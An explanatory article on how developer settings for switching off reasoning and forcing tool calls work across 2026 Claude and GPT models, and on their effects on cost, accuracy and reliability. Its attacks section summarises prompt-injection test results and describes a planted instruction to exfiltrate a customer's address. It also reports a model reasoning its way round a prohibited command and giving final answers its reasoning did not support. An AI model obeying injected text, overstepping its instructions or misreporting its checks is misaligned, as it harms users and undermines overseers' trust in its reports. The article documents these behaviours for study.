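# Switching off reasoning and forcing tool calls in frontier AI models: how these developer controls work and what their removal does to oversight

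## What the two controls are, and which models still accept them

Reasoning control and tool choice are two settings for developers building software on a large language model. Reasoning control determines whether the model may work through a problem in writing before it answers. Tool choice determines whether the model must call a function in the software, such as an order lookup or a payment, or may reply without one. Developers have long been able to switch reasoning off and force a tool call on many commercial models. Several leading models of 2026 reject one or both settings, so the model decides instead of the developer.

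### How an application talks to a model

A developer who builds a chat assistant for a shop rarely runs the model. The company that trained it, the provider, runs it on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for sending requests and receiving responses. Suppose a customer types, "I bought boots three weeks ago, order 4471. Can I still return them?" The shop's program sends the provider a request containing that message, the earlier conversation, the name of a model, the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), and a list of tools, here `look_up_order` and `start_return`. The request also includes the settings, so the program can change them from one request to the next.

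The provider converts most of this into text. According to Anthropic's guide to defining tools, the company's API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and the developer's instructions. The model continues that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The model cannot open the shop's database. If it needs the order, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names `look_up_order` and gives 4471 as the argument. The shop's program does not have to carry out the call, but if it does, it sends the result back in a second request. The model needs that result to tell the customer that the boots arrived nineteen days ago and that the shop takes returns for thirty days. Under the default settings, the model can skip the lookup and still write a fluent answer about an order it has never seen, which is the risk a forced tool call addresses.

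Reasoning is text the model generates for itself before or between its visible outputs. For the boots, the model might write that three weeks is probably inside the return window, that worn boots may be an exception, and that it should check the delivery date before promising anything. Anthropic calls this text "thinking". The API returns it in a separate part of the response called the reasoning block, which is often encrypted or has no readable text.

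### The settings for reasoning

Developers can switch reasoning off entirely by setting the thinking type to `disabled` on Anthropic's API or the reasoning effort to `none` on OpenAI's. The model then starts with its reply or a tool call.

A developer could also set a fixed reasoning budget, such as 4,000 tokens for the boots question. Anthropic calls this older mode extended thinking.

With adaptive reasoning, the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. A customer who writes "thanks, that's all" will probably get an immediate reply, while the boots question may get several lines of reasoning or none. The developer can set only the reasoning effort, which at both providers can be `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` or `max`. A higher level makes longer reasoning more likely but doesn't fix its length.

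Anthropic's support page *Troubleshooting thinking*, which lists the accepted settings for each model, describes adaptive reasoning as "always on" for some models. Developers cannot turn the mode off on these models, but the models still skip reasoning on requests they judge simple. Anthropic tells developers to treat a response without a reasoning block as normal.

One current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, accepts a halfway setting, `between_tools`, in place of `disabled`. With this setting, the model does no reasoning before it responds, but the short updates it writes between tool calls still come back as reasoning blocks. In the shop example, the model would look up the order without deliberating first, and might then write a line noting that the order is inside the window.

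Developers sometimes turn reasoning off when they only want to hide it. A display setting can hide it instead, by blanking the text in the reasoning block while the model still reasons. Anthropic introduced this option in March 2026 and noted that billing stayed the same (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026).

### The settings for tool calls

Anthropic's API has four values for tool choice, and the boots question can come out differently under each:

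- `auto`, the default whenever a request lists tools. The model may look up the order, start the return, or reply straight away.
- `none`. The model has to answer in text, whatever it would have liked to look up.
- `any`. The model must call one of the two tools, and it picks which.
- `tool`, together with a name. The model must call `look_up_order`.

The last two are forced tool calls. OpenAI's counterpart to `any` is `required`. A shop would have reason to be careful with `any`, because the model can satisfy the setting by starting a return for a customer who only asked a question.

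Anthropic forces a tool call by prefilling the answer, which means supplying its first words so that the model must continue from them. According to Anthropic, the API starts the answer as a tool call when the developer selects `any` or `tool`. The model therefore writes no explanation before the call, even if the developer has asked for one.

For the same reason, a forced call leaves no room for reasoning. Anthropic's documentation has described the result in two ways. As of 23 July 2026, the guide to defining tools stated that a request combining thinking with a forced call produced an error. By 21 October, the troubleshooting page said that such a response starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning block. The later account fits Claude Fable 5 better, since reasoning is always on for that model, yet Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists all four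 values of tool choice as accepted on it. On either account, a developer cannot get both reasoning and a forced call in one response. Forcing a call was therefore an indirect way to turn off reasoning for a turn on Fable 5, where developers could not otherwise disable it.

A fifth setting, the strict schema, often appears alongside these. It guarantees that if the model calls a tool, the arguments have the declared form, such as an order number where the shop's program expects one, but it does not guarantee that the model will call a tool. Anthropic used to recommend combining strict schemas with `any`, which guaranteed the call itself. Where the API rejects `any`, only the guarantee about form remains.

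### What the providers withdrew, and when

Anthropic removed fixed budgets first. It deprecated them on 5 February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 and recommended adaptive reasoning for that model. Old requests still worked, but developers were advised not to write new ones with budgets. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, rejects requests that include a budget with a 400 error, the standard code for a request that the server will not process. Claude Sonnet 5 brought the same change to the mid-priced line on 30 June.

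Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still accept `disabled`, though they do not reason unless the developer turns reasoning on. The first models to reject it were those that Anthropic places above Opus. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April for invited users doing defensive cybersecurity work, rejects `disabled` but, unusually, still accepts a budget. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first model open to any customer that rejected `disabled`. It also rejects budgets.

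The Opus line then moved in the same direction, in steps:

- Opus 4.6 to 4.8: reasoning is off by default.
- Opus 5, released on 24 July: reasoning is on by default, and the API accepts `disabled` only at effort `high` or below. Anthropic flagged this as a breaking change from Opus 4.8.
- Opus 5.5, on the market by 21 October: reasoning is always on.

If developers had left the reasoning setting at its default, changing only the model name in their requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 switched them from no reasoning to adaptive reasoning.

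Support for forced tool calls has been less consistent. Anthropic listed Mythos Preview as rejecting `any` and `tool`, but Fable 5 accepted both. Twelve weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, which both reject them again. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, this is because a forced call would skip the reasoning. `auto` and `none` still work.

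Requests can break this way even when the developer never wrote Anthropic's setting. LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a program call many providers' models in one format, translates OpenAI's `required` into Anthropic's `any`. A LiteLLM request with `required` therefore worked on Fable 5, but the same request fails on Fable 5.1.

Two older controls disappeared over the same months. One was prefill, which let developers write the start of the model's answer. They could begin it with an opening brace, for instance, so that the model had to continue in JSON, a common data format. Opus 4.6 dropped support for prefill in February, and both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 return a 400 error if a request includes it. Anthropic kept using prefill to force tool calls after developers lost access to it, and its tool guide still showed a forced call on Opus 4.8 in July.

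Some models also no longer let developers change the sampling settings. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Temperature controls how readily it picks less probable tokens, while `top_p` and `top_k` limit which tokens it can pick from. Developers who wanted repeatable answers lowered the temperature. Anthropic's Opus models from 4.7 on, and Sonnet 5, reject any value other than the default for these settings. On 20 August, Anthropic removed all three parameters from the message functions of its Python library.

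*Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to its current model family, tells developers to remove the sampling settings `temperature` and `top_p` from any request whose reasoning effort is not `none`, along with the settings that returned the probabilities of alternative tokens. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, has no `none` level, so developers who move to it can no longer turn reasoning off or use the sampling settings. GPT-6.1 Sol also lacks the `none` level, although its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, has it. In the Sol line, as in Opus, the newer model therefore rejects a setting that the older one accepts.

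### Where current models stand

The table shows which controls Anthropic's and OpenAI's current models accept as of late 2026, and includes three older Anthropic models to show what changed. "No refusal listed" means that the provider offers forced calls in general and has not named the model as an exception. "Unconfirmed" marks two models to which Anthropic's stated reason for refusing forced calls would apply, but its documentation does not make clear whether they refuse them.

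| Model | Can reasoning be off? | Can a call be forced? | Reasoning off and call forced in one request? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | Unconfirmed | No | Anthropic, 20 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Unconfirmed | No | Anthropic, 20 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | In part: `between_tools`, at effort `high` or below | No refusal listed | No conflict listed, with `between_tools` | Anthropic, 21 Oct 2026 |
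| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at effort `high` or below | No refusal listed | No conflict listed, at `high` or below | Anthropic, 21 Oct 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | No | No | Anthropic, 21 Oct 2026; calls, Anthropic, 1 Sept 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at effort `high` or below | No refusal listed | No conflict listed, at `high` or below | Anthropic, 21 Oct 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | Yes | No, though a forced call skips reasoning | Anthropic, 21 Oct 2026; calls, Anthropic, Sept 2026 |
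| GPT-6 Astra | No; `low` is the minimum | No refusal listed | No | OpenAI, 25 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No; `low` is the minimum | No refusal listed | No | OpenAI, 25 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes, with `none` | No refusal listed | No conflict listed | OpenAI, 25 Nov 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes, with `none` | No refusal listed | No conflict listed | OpenAI, 25 Nov 2026 |

Among current models, the cheaper and faster ones still let developers switch reasoning off. These include Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for high-volume work such as classification and routing, and Luna, which OpenAI describes as its fastest and most cost-effective model. The most powerful models from both companies no longer have the switch, and neither does Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends as the starting point for most workloads. The removal therefore also affects developers who aren't looking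 for the most powerful model.

Fable 5.2 is the newest Anthropic model in the table. Its announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is dated 9 November. Reasoning is always on, as it was on Fable 5.1, and the release also extended the restrictions on reasoning blocks described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* to every account. It is unclear whether the model accepts forced calls. Anthropic's reason for refusing them on Fable 5.1 applies to any model whose reasoning is always on, which would include Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. However, Fable 5 accepted forced calls even though its reasoning was always on. A developer planning a migration would do well to assume that forced calls will be refused, and to test this.

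GPT-6 Astra's support for `required` is also uncertain, but less so. The model's reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists function calling (OpenAI's term for tool calls) as a supported feature with no exception for `required`, and OpenAI's list of limitations for the family does not mention forced calls. This is decent evidence that the setting still works, but neither source states it directly.

OpenAI has two endpoints, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can make tool calls only through Responses. GPT-6 Sol and Luna can make them through Chat Completions only if reasoning effort is set to `none`. A shop that keeps its old Chat Completions code therefore has to switch reasoning off if it wants Luna to look up order 4471.

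Anthropic's smaller permissions also come with limits on effort that a "yes" in a table doesn't show. On Opus 5, the API checks the combination of `disabled` and effort on every request, so a program that raises effort to `xhigh` for a difficult complaint gets an error unless it also turns reasoning on. Haiku 5.5 is stricter. With reasoning off, a developer cannot change the effort level partway through a conversation, even from `high` to `low`. Sonnet 5.5 has the same rule under `between_tools`.

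A program can check part of this through Anthropic's Models API, which returns each model's capabilities in machine-readable form. One field reports whether the model accepts `disabled`, and another whether it accepts `between_tools`. Even if the model accepts a setting, the API may still reject a particular request because of its effort level. The overview describes no such field for forced calls. On Fable 5.1, however, the endpoint that counts a request's tokens applies the same check on tool choice as the one that generates answers. If that holds for later models, a developer can send the boots request to the token-counting endpoint with `look_up_order` forced and learn whether the API accepts it without generating a reply.

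The table has no row for Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon is one of the competitors in the benchmark comparison on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table therefore cannot show whether the whole industry is moving the same way.

Open-weight models are also missing from it. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without going through the provider's API. Whoever runs it controls how it generates text and can write the opening of a tool call into the answer, exactly as Anthropic's API does under `any`, and no provider can reject the request with a 400 error. A model trained to always reason first may still handle the forced opening badly. If the shop rents the same model from a hosting company, the host decides which settings to offer.

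## What changes when reasoning is switched off

Developers can still switch reasoning off in Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Luna, which saves the money and time spent on it. The effect on the answers is harder to predict, because Anthropic says that reasoning improves them but gives few figures. The best measurements are of attacks on the model, and they are mixed. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to attack in coding tasks but harder to attack in a browser. For an application that depends on tools, like the shop's assistant, it is better to try a low effort level first, because Opus 5 without reasoning sometimes writes a tool call that never runs.

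### Cost and waiting time

Anthropic bills reasoning at the same rate as the answer, which is $25 per million tokens on Opus 5. If the model writes 600 tokens of reasoning about the boots and a 100-token reply, the reasoning costs 1.5 cents and the reply a quarter of a cent, so switching reasoning off would remove six-sevenths of the output cost. A shop can check its own ratio with the response field `usage.output_tokens_details.thinking_tokens`, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes as the number of billed tokens that were reasoning.

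Lowering the effort level can capture most of that saving. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes an automated cost review of four benchmarks that ran on Claude Opus 5.5. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the review set effort to `low`. Reasoning tokens fell by about 84%, and accuracy changed by less than a point. If the shop's questions behaved the same way, switching reasoning off entirely could save only the remaining 16% or so of reasoning tokens. The total bill for LegalBench fell by about 67%, but that figure also includes savings from prompt caching and cheaper batch processing, which the review introduced as well.

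Prompt caching makes it less attractive to keep reasoning off for easy messages and turn it on for hard ones, as some developers plan to do. With caching, the provider stores its processed version of a conversation and charges a fraction of the normal price to reuse it. Anthropic's API includes the reasoning setting in what it stores, so changing the setting mid-conversation forces the API to process the earlier messages again. On Opus 5, according to Martin, developers can change the effort level mid-conversation without losing the cache.

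If the shop's program changes the reasoning setting after the model has asked for order 4471 but before the program returns the result, the API runs the next request without reasoning and reports no error, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*.

Reasoning also makes the customer wait longer, because no answer appears until it ends. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its advice to developers how many seconds this adds, and the delay will differ between a "thanks" and a disputed refund.

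Two other measures let users see a response sooner without switching off reasoning. According to Anthropic, hiding the reasoning text lets the visible answer start streaming sooner. The model still generates the reasoning, but the server doesn't send it first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier model, suggests asking for a short opening message before the first tool call. The customer would read "I'll check when your boots arrived" while the model works, which makes the assistant look less stuck but doesn't make the full answer arrive sooner.

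### Length, format and hidden text

Developers also switch reasoning off to get shorter answers, but the evidence that this works is weak. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that lowering effort reduces the model's reasoning without reliably shortening the visible reply. This finding concerns effort rather than the off switch, but it suggests that the length of the reply does not closely follow the length of the reasoning. Anthropic recommends asking for brevity in the prompt, and OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a separate setting for reply length, `text.verbosity`.

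Switching reasoning off has the benefit of making the response format more uniform. With reasoning on, a response may begin with a reasoning block, and under adaptive reasoning that block appears on only some turns. A program that treats the first part of the response as the reply will sometimes show the customer an empty message. With reasoning off on Opus 5 or Haiku 5.5, the first part is text or a tool call. The shop can get the same reliability with reasoning on if its program selects parts of the response by type instead of position.

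The better argument for switching reasoning off is that the developer no longer has to handle hidden text. Anthropic warns that reasoning blocks can contain private information, which nobody can see by inspecting a transcript because the blocks are encrypted. A shop that stores its conversations could therefore be storing text about its customers that it cannot read. Its program also has to send the blocks back unaltered with each tool result, or the API rejects the request. But switching reasoning off also removes any record of how the model reached its answer, which matters if the shop later has to explain a wrong one.

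### Accuracy

According to Anthropic, reasoning helps because a model that answers in one pass cannot try an approach, check it and drop it. To answer the question about the boots, the model has to combine the delivery date, the thirty-day limit and a possible exception for worn goods before its first word commits it to yes or no. Anthropic says maths, coding, analysis and long tool-using tasks benefit from reasoning, but gives no scores with and without it to show by how much.

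Anthropic says that Opus 5 does better on most tasks with reasoning at `low` effort than with reasoning off, at a similar cost. Of the company's claims, this one bears most directly on a developer's choice, because if it is right, there is rarely a good reason to switch reasoning off. Anthropic gives no figure, list of tasks or description of any test, so the claim is best treated as advice from a company that knows the model well.

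The nearest thing to a measurement on current models compares effort levels. Martin gives these results:

- On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of 50 hard programming tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at `low` effort and 30.9% at `max`. The cost per task rose from $5.35 to $19.00.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 53% at `low` and about 61% at `max`, without tools. The cost per question rose from about $0.30 to about $2.23, and the last step up to `max` bought only half a point, which was within the noise.

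Together with the LegalBench results, this suggests that extra reasoning helps a lot in hard programming and almost not at all in some classification-like work. It does not show what happens when reasoning is switched off, because neither Fable model can run without it. Effort also changes how many tool calls a model makes, so some of the gain may come from extra tool calls rather than extra reasoning.

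More reasoning can also make a model worse. People outside Anthropic who tried Opus 5 before its release reported that it overthought and did worse at higher effort levels, according to its system card, Anthropic's release document on the model's capabilities and safety tests.

In an older experiment, Anthropic compared reasoning modes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on the airline part of Tau-Bench, which simulates customer service conversations. Built-in reasoning scored about the same as a "think" tool, which gives the model a place to write notes during a task. The model did best when it had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests, scoring significantly higher than with built-in reasoning. For that model, guidance on how to reason mattered more than the choice of reasoning mechanism.

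Developers should be careful about copying this today. Opus 5 may refuse a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning, and instructions to use a scratchpad caused a different failure, described below, on Opus 5.5.

Martin also reports on a customer support benchmark, the closest published case to the boots question. An automated search started from Opus 4.8 at `high` effort and ended with Claude Sonnet 5 at `low` effort and a revised prompt. On 14 tickets not used in the search, the score rose from 78.6% to 90.5%, at about a fifth of the cost. The sample is small, and because the model, effort and prompt all changed at once, the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that a cheaper model with little reasoning can be good enough for support work.

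A shop can test its own case by running the same customer messages with reasoning off, at `low` effort and at its usual effort. It should run each message several times and record correct answers, missed lookups, reasoning tokens and seconds before the first text. The messages should include awkward ones, such as a question about an order that arrived in two parcels, because all the settings will probably handle the easy ones.

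### Tool calls that never run

A model makes a tool call by writing text in a special format, which the API has to recognise before the program can act on it. Anthropic reports that with reasoning off, Opus 5 occasionally writes the call into its visible reply instead.

In the shop, the customer would see something like `look_up_order` and 4471 in the middle of a sentence. The response would contain no tool call, so the API would end the turn normally. The program would have nothing to run and no error to log, and the order would not be looked up. The faulty reply also stays in the conversation, which the program sends back with the next message. Anthropic says this affects later turns, presumably because the model has an example of a written-out call to imitate.

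Anthropic does not say how often the failure occurs. It is most common in work that uses tools heavily, such as search, where a missing result also does the most damage. A developer who keeps reasoning off can have the program scan each reply for the names of its tools before displaying it.

The other fault is that, with reasoning off, Opus 5 can put the tags that normally enclose its reasoning, or other internal tags, into the visible reply. Tags are markers in angle brackets that separate one kind of text from another. According to Anthropic, telling the model in the system prompt not to think or reason increases this leakage, and developers should delete any such instruction. A general ban on internal tags also works better than one that names the reasoning tags.

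Anthropic mainly advises developers to turn reasoning back on and lower the effort. For applications that must keep reasoning off, it suggests a single instruction telling the model that it may write a brief sentence before using a tool, that it should say when no tool fits the request instead of guessing, and that it should leave internal and system tags out of its response. Anthropic does not explain why letting the model write a sentence first would help. The sentence may give the model a place to prepare the call, which it would usually do in its reasoning.

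Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5 can skip a necessary tool call when reasoning is off and the developer has asked for the answer in JSON. A scan for leaked calls would not catch this, because the text contains no call.

Such failures can also happen with reasoning on. Martin ran Opus 5.5, whose reasoning is always on, with an old prompt that told it to work through problems in a scratchpad. On three support tickets, the model wrote the tool call inside its reasoning and never made it. The programmer Armin Ronacher reports on his blog that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 called an editing tool with made-up argument names, which older Claude models did not do. He does not tie this to the reasoning setting. A strict schema can prevent invented arguments, but it does not help when the model writes the call inside its reasoning.

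### Attacks, refusals and honesty

The most detailed comparison of models with and without reasoning is in the system card of Claude Sonnet 5, for which Anthropic tested several models against prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads through a tool. For example, a product page might contain an instruction for the shop's assistant to send the customer's address elsewhere.

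Shade, an automated attack system from the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic tested browser use in 129 web environments containing attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the model had no additional safeguards.

| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
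|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 12.71% | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 45.26% | 14.4% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |

In coding, reasoning made the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, considerably harder to attack. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 are probably too high in both modes because Shade had trained against that model, but Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern. Sonnet 5 resisted almost every coding attack with or without reasoning, but in computer use it was nearly three times as vulnerable without reasoning as with it.

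In the browser tests, by contrast, Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable with reasoning on. Attacks succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 environments with reasoning and in 60 without it. That gap is too wide to dismiss as noise, and Anthropic doesn't explain it. Perhaps the testers had developed their attacks against models that were reasoning, or perhaps Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned its way into following the hidden instruction. The gap nearly disappears on Opus 5, for which Anthropic reports attack success rates of 3.70% with reasoning and 4.30% without.

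The choice of model therefore matters more than the reasoning setting in most of these tests. Safeguards also matter a great deal. With Anthropic's browser safeguards in place, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.08% of attempts in both modes. But Anthropic built those safeguards for its own browser products, so developers who work directly with the API may not have them. The figures also cover only Claude models, so they can't be used to predict how `none` affects GPT-6 Luna.

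The published refusal rates don't show whether switching off reasoning changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, because they average runs with and without reasoning. Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful computer tasks, such as unauthorised surveillance. Sonnet 5 refused 84.68% of the time and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%, but either model's refusal rate could differ greatly between the two modes.

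The evidence on honesty comes only from models that were reasoning. Anthropic used automated summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the training of Opus 5. The clearest problem was confident final answers that the reasoning could not support. Given a visual puzzle about a folded cube, the model guessed B in its reasoning, then told the user it had checked how the diagonals met. In another episode, the model repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 in its reasoning but answered 0.82.

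A model can also use its reasoning to justify breaking a rule. During internal use at Anthropic, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command that its instructions prohibited. Its reasoning mentioned the rule but concluded that it did not apply. Anthropic saw attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. These cases show that reasoning does not guarantee an honest answer or an obedient model, but without matching tests with reasoning off, they cannot show that switching it off would make either more likely.

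### `between_tools` and the limit on effort

On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the closest a developer can get to switching reasoning off is the `between_tools` setting. If the request lists no tools, the response contains only text, as on Sonnet 5 with reasoning disabled. If it lists tools, some updates between calls arrive as reasoning blocks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, these are the updates longer than a sentence or two, while shorter ones remain ordinary text.

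Those blocks contain readable summaries, so developers see more with this setting than with the default, which returns empty reasoning blocks. With this setting, a shop that displays only the ordinary text will also stop showing customers some of the updates they used to see. A developer who chose the setting to avoid handling reasoning blocks will still have to handle them whenever the model uses tools.

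Developers cannot use the setting to restore forced calls either. Sonnet 5.5 rejects both `any` and `tool`, according to the migration guide, although Anthropic's October list of errors did not mention this. Anthropic also names Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 among the models that reject forced calls, which settles the two cases its earlier documentation left open.

Developers cannot switch reasoning off above `high` effort on Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic doesn't explain this limit, but a likely reason is that the two settings conflict. Effort controls how much work the model puts into the whole response, and reasoning is a large part of that work. Setting effort to `max` with reasoning off would call for the most work while removing the step where the model does much of it, and the model might then do some of that work in the visible reply. Opus 4.8 accepts the combination, so it is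 technically possible.

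## How predictable a model is when it sets its own reasoning depth

Developers who use Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra can influence how much the model reasons, but they cannot set the exact amount. Small tests suggest that higher effort levels often produce extra reasoning on work that does not need it. The more serious problem is too little reasoning on work that does need it. During a dispute over Anthropic's coding tool in spring 2026, an Anthropic employee found that the model had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning, even though the effort level was high. Developers can find such turns by recording how much the model reasons on each one, but an average across turns can hide them.

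### Budgets, effort levels and output limits

A reasoning budget, an effort level and an output limit all affect how many tokens a model generates, but only the output limit is a hard maximum.

A budget is a target for how many tokens Claude uses to reason. Claude may stop well before reaching it, but it does reason on every request when a budget is set. On the models that still accept a budget, Anthropic requires at least 1,024 tokens and suggests 16,000 or more for complex tasks. Anthropic still describes budgets as useful for work that needs predictable waiting times or precise control over the cost of reasoning, but developers who want this have to stay on an older model.

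Effort is a looser instruction. *不是最大模型就最好！Claude官方公開省Token秘訣 Fable、Sonnet最佳分工曝光* (吳, 2026) summarises a July 2026 post on X in which Anthropic explained that effort governs how many files Claude reads and how many checks it runs before it replies, as well as how much it reasons. At lower levels, Claude is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to work it out. At `high`, the shop's assistant might look up order 4471 and then check the policy on worn boots. At `low`, it might ask the customer when the boots arrived, although the date is in the shop's database.

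Anthropic advises developers to check the prompt, the tools and the context before changing the effort level. If the model had all the information and still failed, it may not be capable enough. If it failed because it read too little or skipped a check, more effort may help.

The default effort level can change from one model to the next. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 defaults to `medium`, whereas Opus 5 defaulted to `high`. Anthropic reports that the newer model at `medium` matches or beats the older one at `high` in coding and knowledge work, so the lower default may do no harm. But if developers who never set effort switch to the new model, their effort level will change, and their earlier measurements of cost and depth will no longer apply.

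The output limit, `max_tokens` on Anthropic's API, stops the response at a set number of tokens, even if the model hasn't finished. Reasoning tokens count towards the limit, even when the API hides the reasoning text. Suppose the shop allows 500 tokens because its replies rarely exceed 100. If the model needs 600 tokens of reasoning for the boots question, it reaches the limit before it starts its reply. The shop gets back a stop reason of `max_tokens` instead of a reply, and still pays for the 500 tokens.

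Anthropic tells developers whose answers are cut off to raise the limit or lower the effort. This is likely to happen when they upgrade, because a limit that suited Opus 5 with reasoning off may be too low for Opus 5.5. A tight limit is also a poor way to save money, since the developer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

### When the model skips reasoning

In adaptive mode, how readily a model skips reasoning depends on the effort level. According to *Adaptive thinking*, AWS's guide for Claude customers, models such as Opus 4.6 skip reasoning on simple tasks at `low` and may skip it on very simple ones at `medium`. The guide's table lists Claude as always reasoning at `high`, but its text describes it as "almost always" reasoning. AWS calls effort "soft guidance", which suggests that developers should not rely on the table.

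Skipping reasoning saves money when the user is only saying thank you, but it is risky on messages that only look simple, such as "Can I still return them?" The model has to judge how hard a question is before reasoning about it, and it may need that reasoning to notice the difficulty.

Developers can also steer reasoning through the prompt. AWS suggests instructing Claude in the system prompt to reason only when doing so will meaningfully improve the answer, and to respond directly when in doubt. It warns that this instruction can lower quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning, and recommends trying a lower effort level first.

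Instructions to think carefully may not suit the next model. For Opus 4.7 at low effort, Anthropic suggested a line telling the model to think carefully about multistep problems. For Opus 5.5, it suggests that chat applications consider removing such lines. Search Engine Journal reports that when Anthropic removed one from a chat product, replies started sooner, with no clear decline in quality.

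### Whether extra effort goes where it helps

Higher effort brought no benefit in two small tests. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, gave one mid-tier model a piece of code with eight planted faults and a set of ten maths and counting problems. He ran each test three times at each of three effort levels, `low`, `medium` and `high`. All 18 runs earned full marks. At `high`, the model took about 50% longer than at `low` on the code and about a third longer on the problems.

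*Low-effort-first reasoning* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 tasks, mostly routine work such as arithmetic and data extraction. The model passed 16 of them at every effort level, but the test cost 1.2 cents at `low` and 2.1 cents at `high`. It always failed the remaining task, which was counting a letter across two words.

They also tried starting every task at `low` and moving up a level only when an automatic check rejected the answer. This cost 29% less than using `high` throughout, but more than using `low` throughout, because of retries on the letter-counting task, which no effort level could fix. A shop would gain from this method only if some of its questions needed more effort and its program could detect wrong answers. A program can easily check whether JSON is valid, but checking whether the shop should accept worn boots is much harder.

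Both tests show that a developer can pay for reasoning that changes nothing. They cannot show where higher effort helps, because the model already succeeded at `low` on almost everything. On the hard programming tasks that Martin describes, Claude Fable 5's score more than doubled between `low` and `max`. Saxton also quotes Martin's warning that effort "can be miscalibrated in either direction". The model may stop before it has enough evidence if effort is too low, or keep deliberating with no evidence left to consider if effort is too high, which can make the answer worse.

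These comparisons give one score for each effort level, so they do not show whether the model skipped reasoning on the turns it got wrong, which became the issue in the dispute over Claude Code.

### The disputes over Claude Code and GPT-5

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which Claude reads and edits a software project's files. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, complained on GitHub that the tool had become less effective since about February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

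*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses nearly 18,000 reasoning blocks and 235,000 tool calls, totals that match those in Laurenzo's complaint. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning text in early March, so the analysis estimated its length from the signature, an encoded string attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks that still had readable text, signature length and text length had a correlation of 0.97. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in the ten days ending 8 February to about 720 in late February and about 600 from 12 March.

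The model's behaviour also changed. It read 6.6 files per edit until mid-February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

The length estimate is fairly convincing, but the cause of the change is less clear. The data came from one user's projects, and Claude wrote the analysis. The user also ran one to three parallel sessions in February and five to ten or more in early March, so the work itself had changed.

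One of the most striking figures is especially weak evidence. A script flagged the model for stopping early or avoiding responsibility 173 times after 8 March and not once before that date. The user had built the script's list of phrases from incidents in the bad period, so it was likely to find more matches in that period.

The analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. The evidence was that reasoning length varied by hour of the day, but the hour with the longest reasoning contained only 13 blocks.

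Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, denied that hiding the text had reduced the reasoning, but he named two changes that could have. Claude Code had made adaptive reasoning the default on 9 February, with Opus 4.6, and `medium` effort the default in early March. The first change came the day after the analysis's baseline ended, so the February fall coincided with both a new model and a new way of allocating reasoning, and the data cannot separate their effects.

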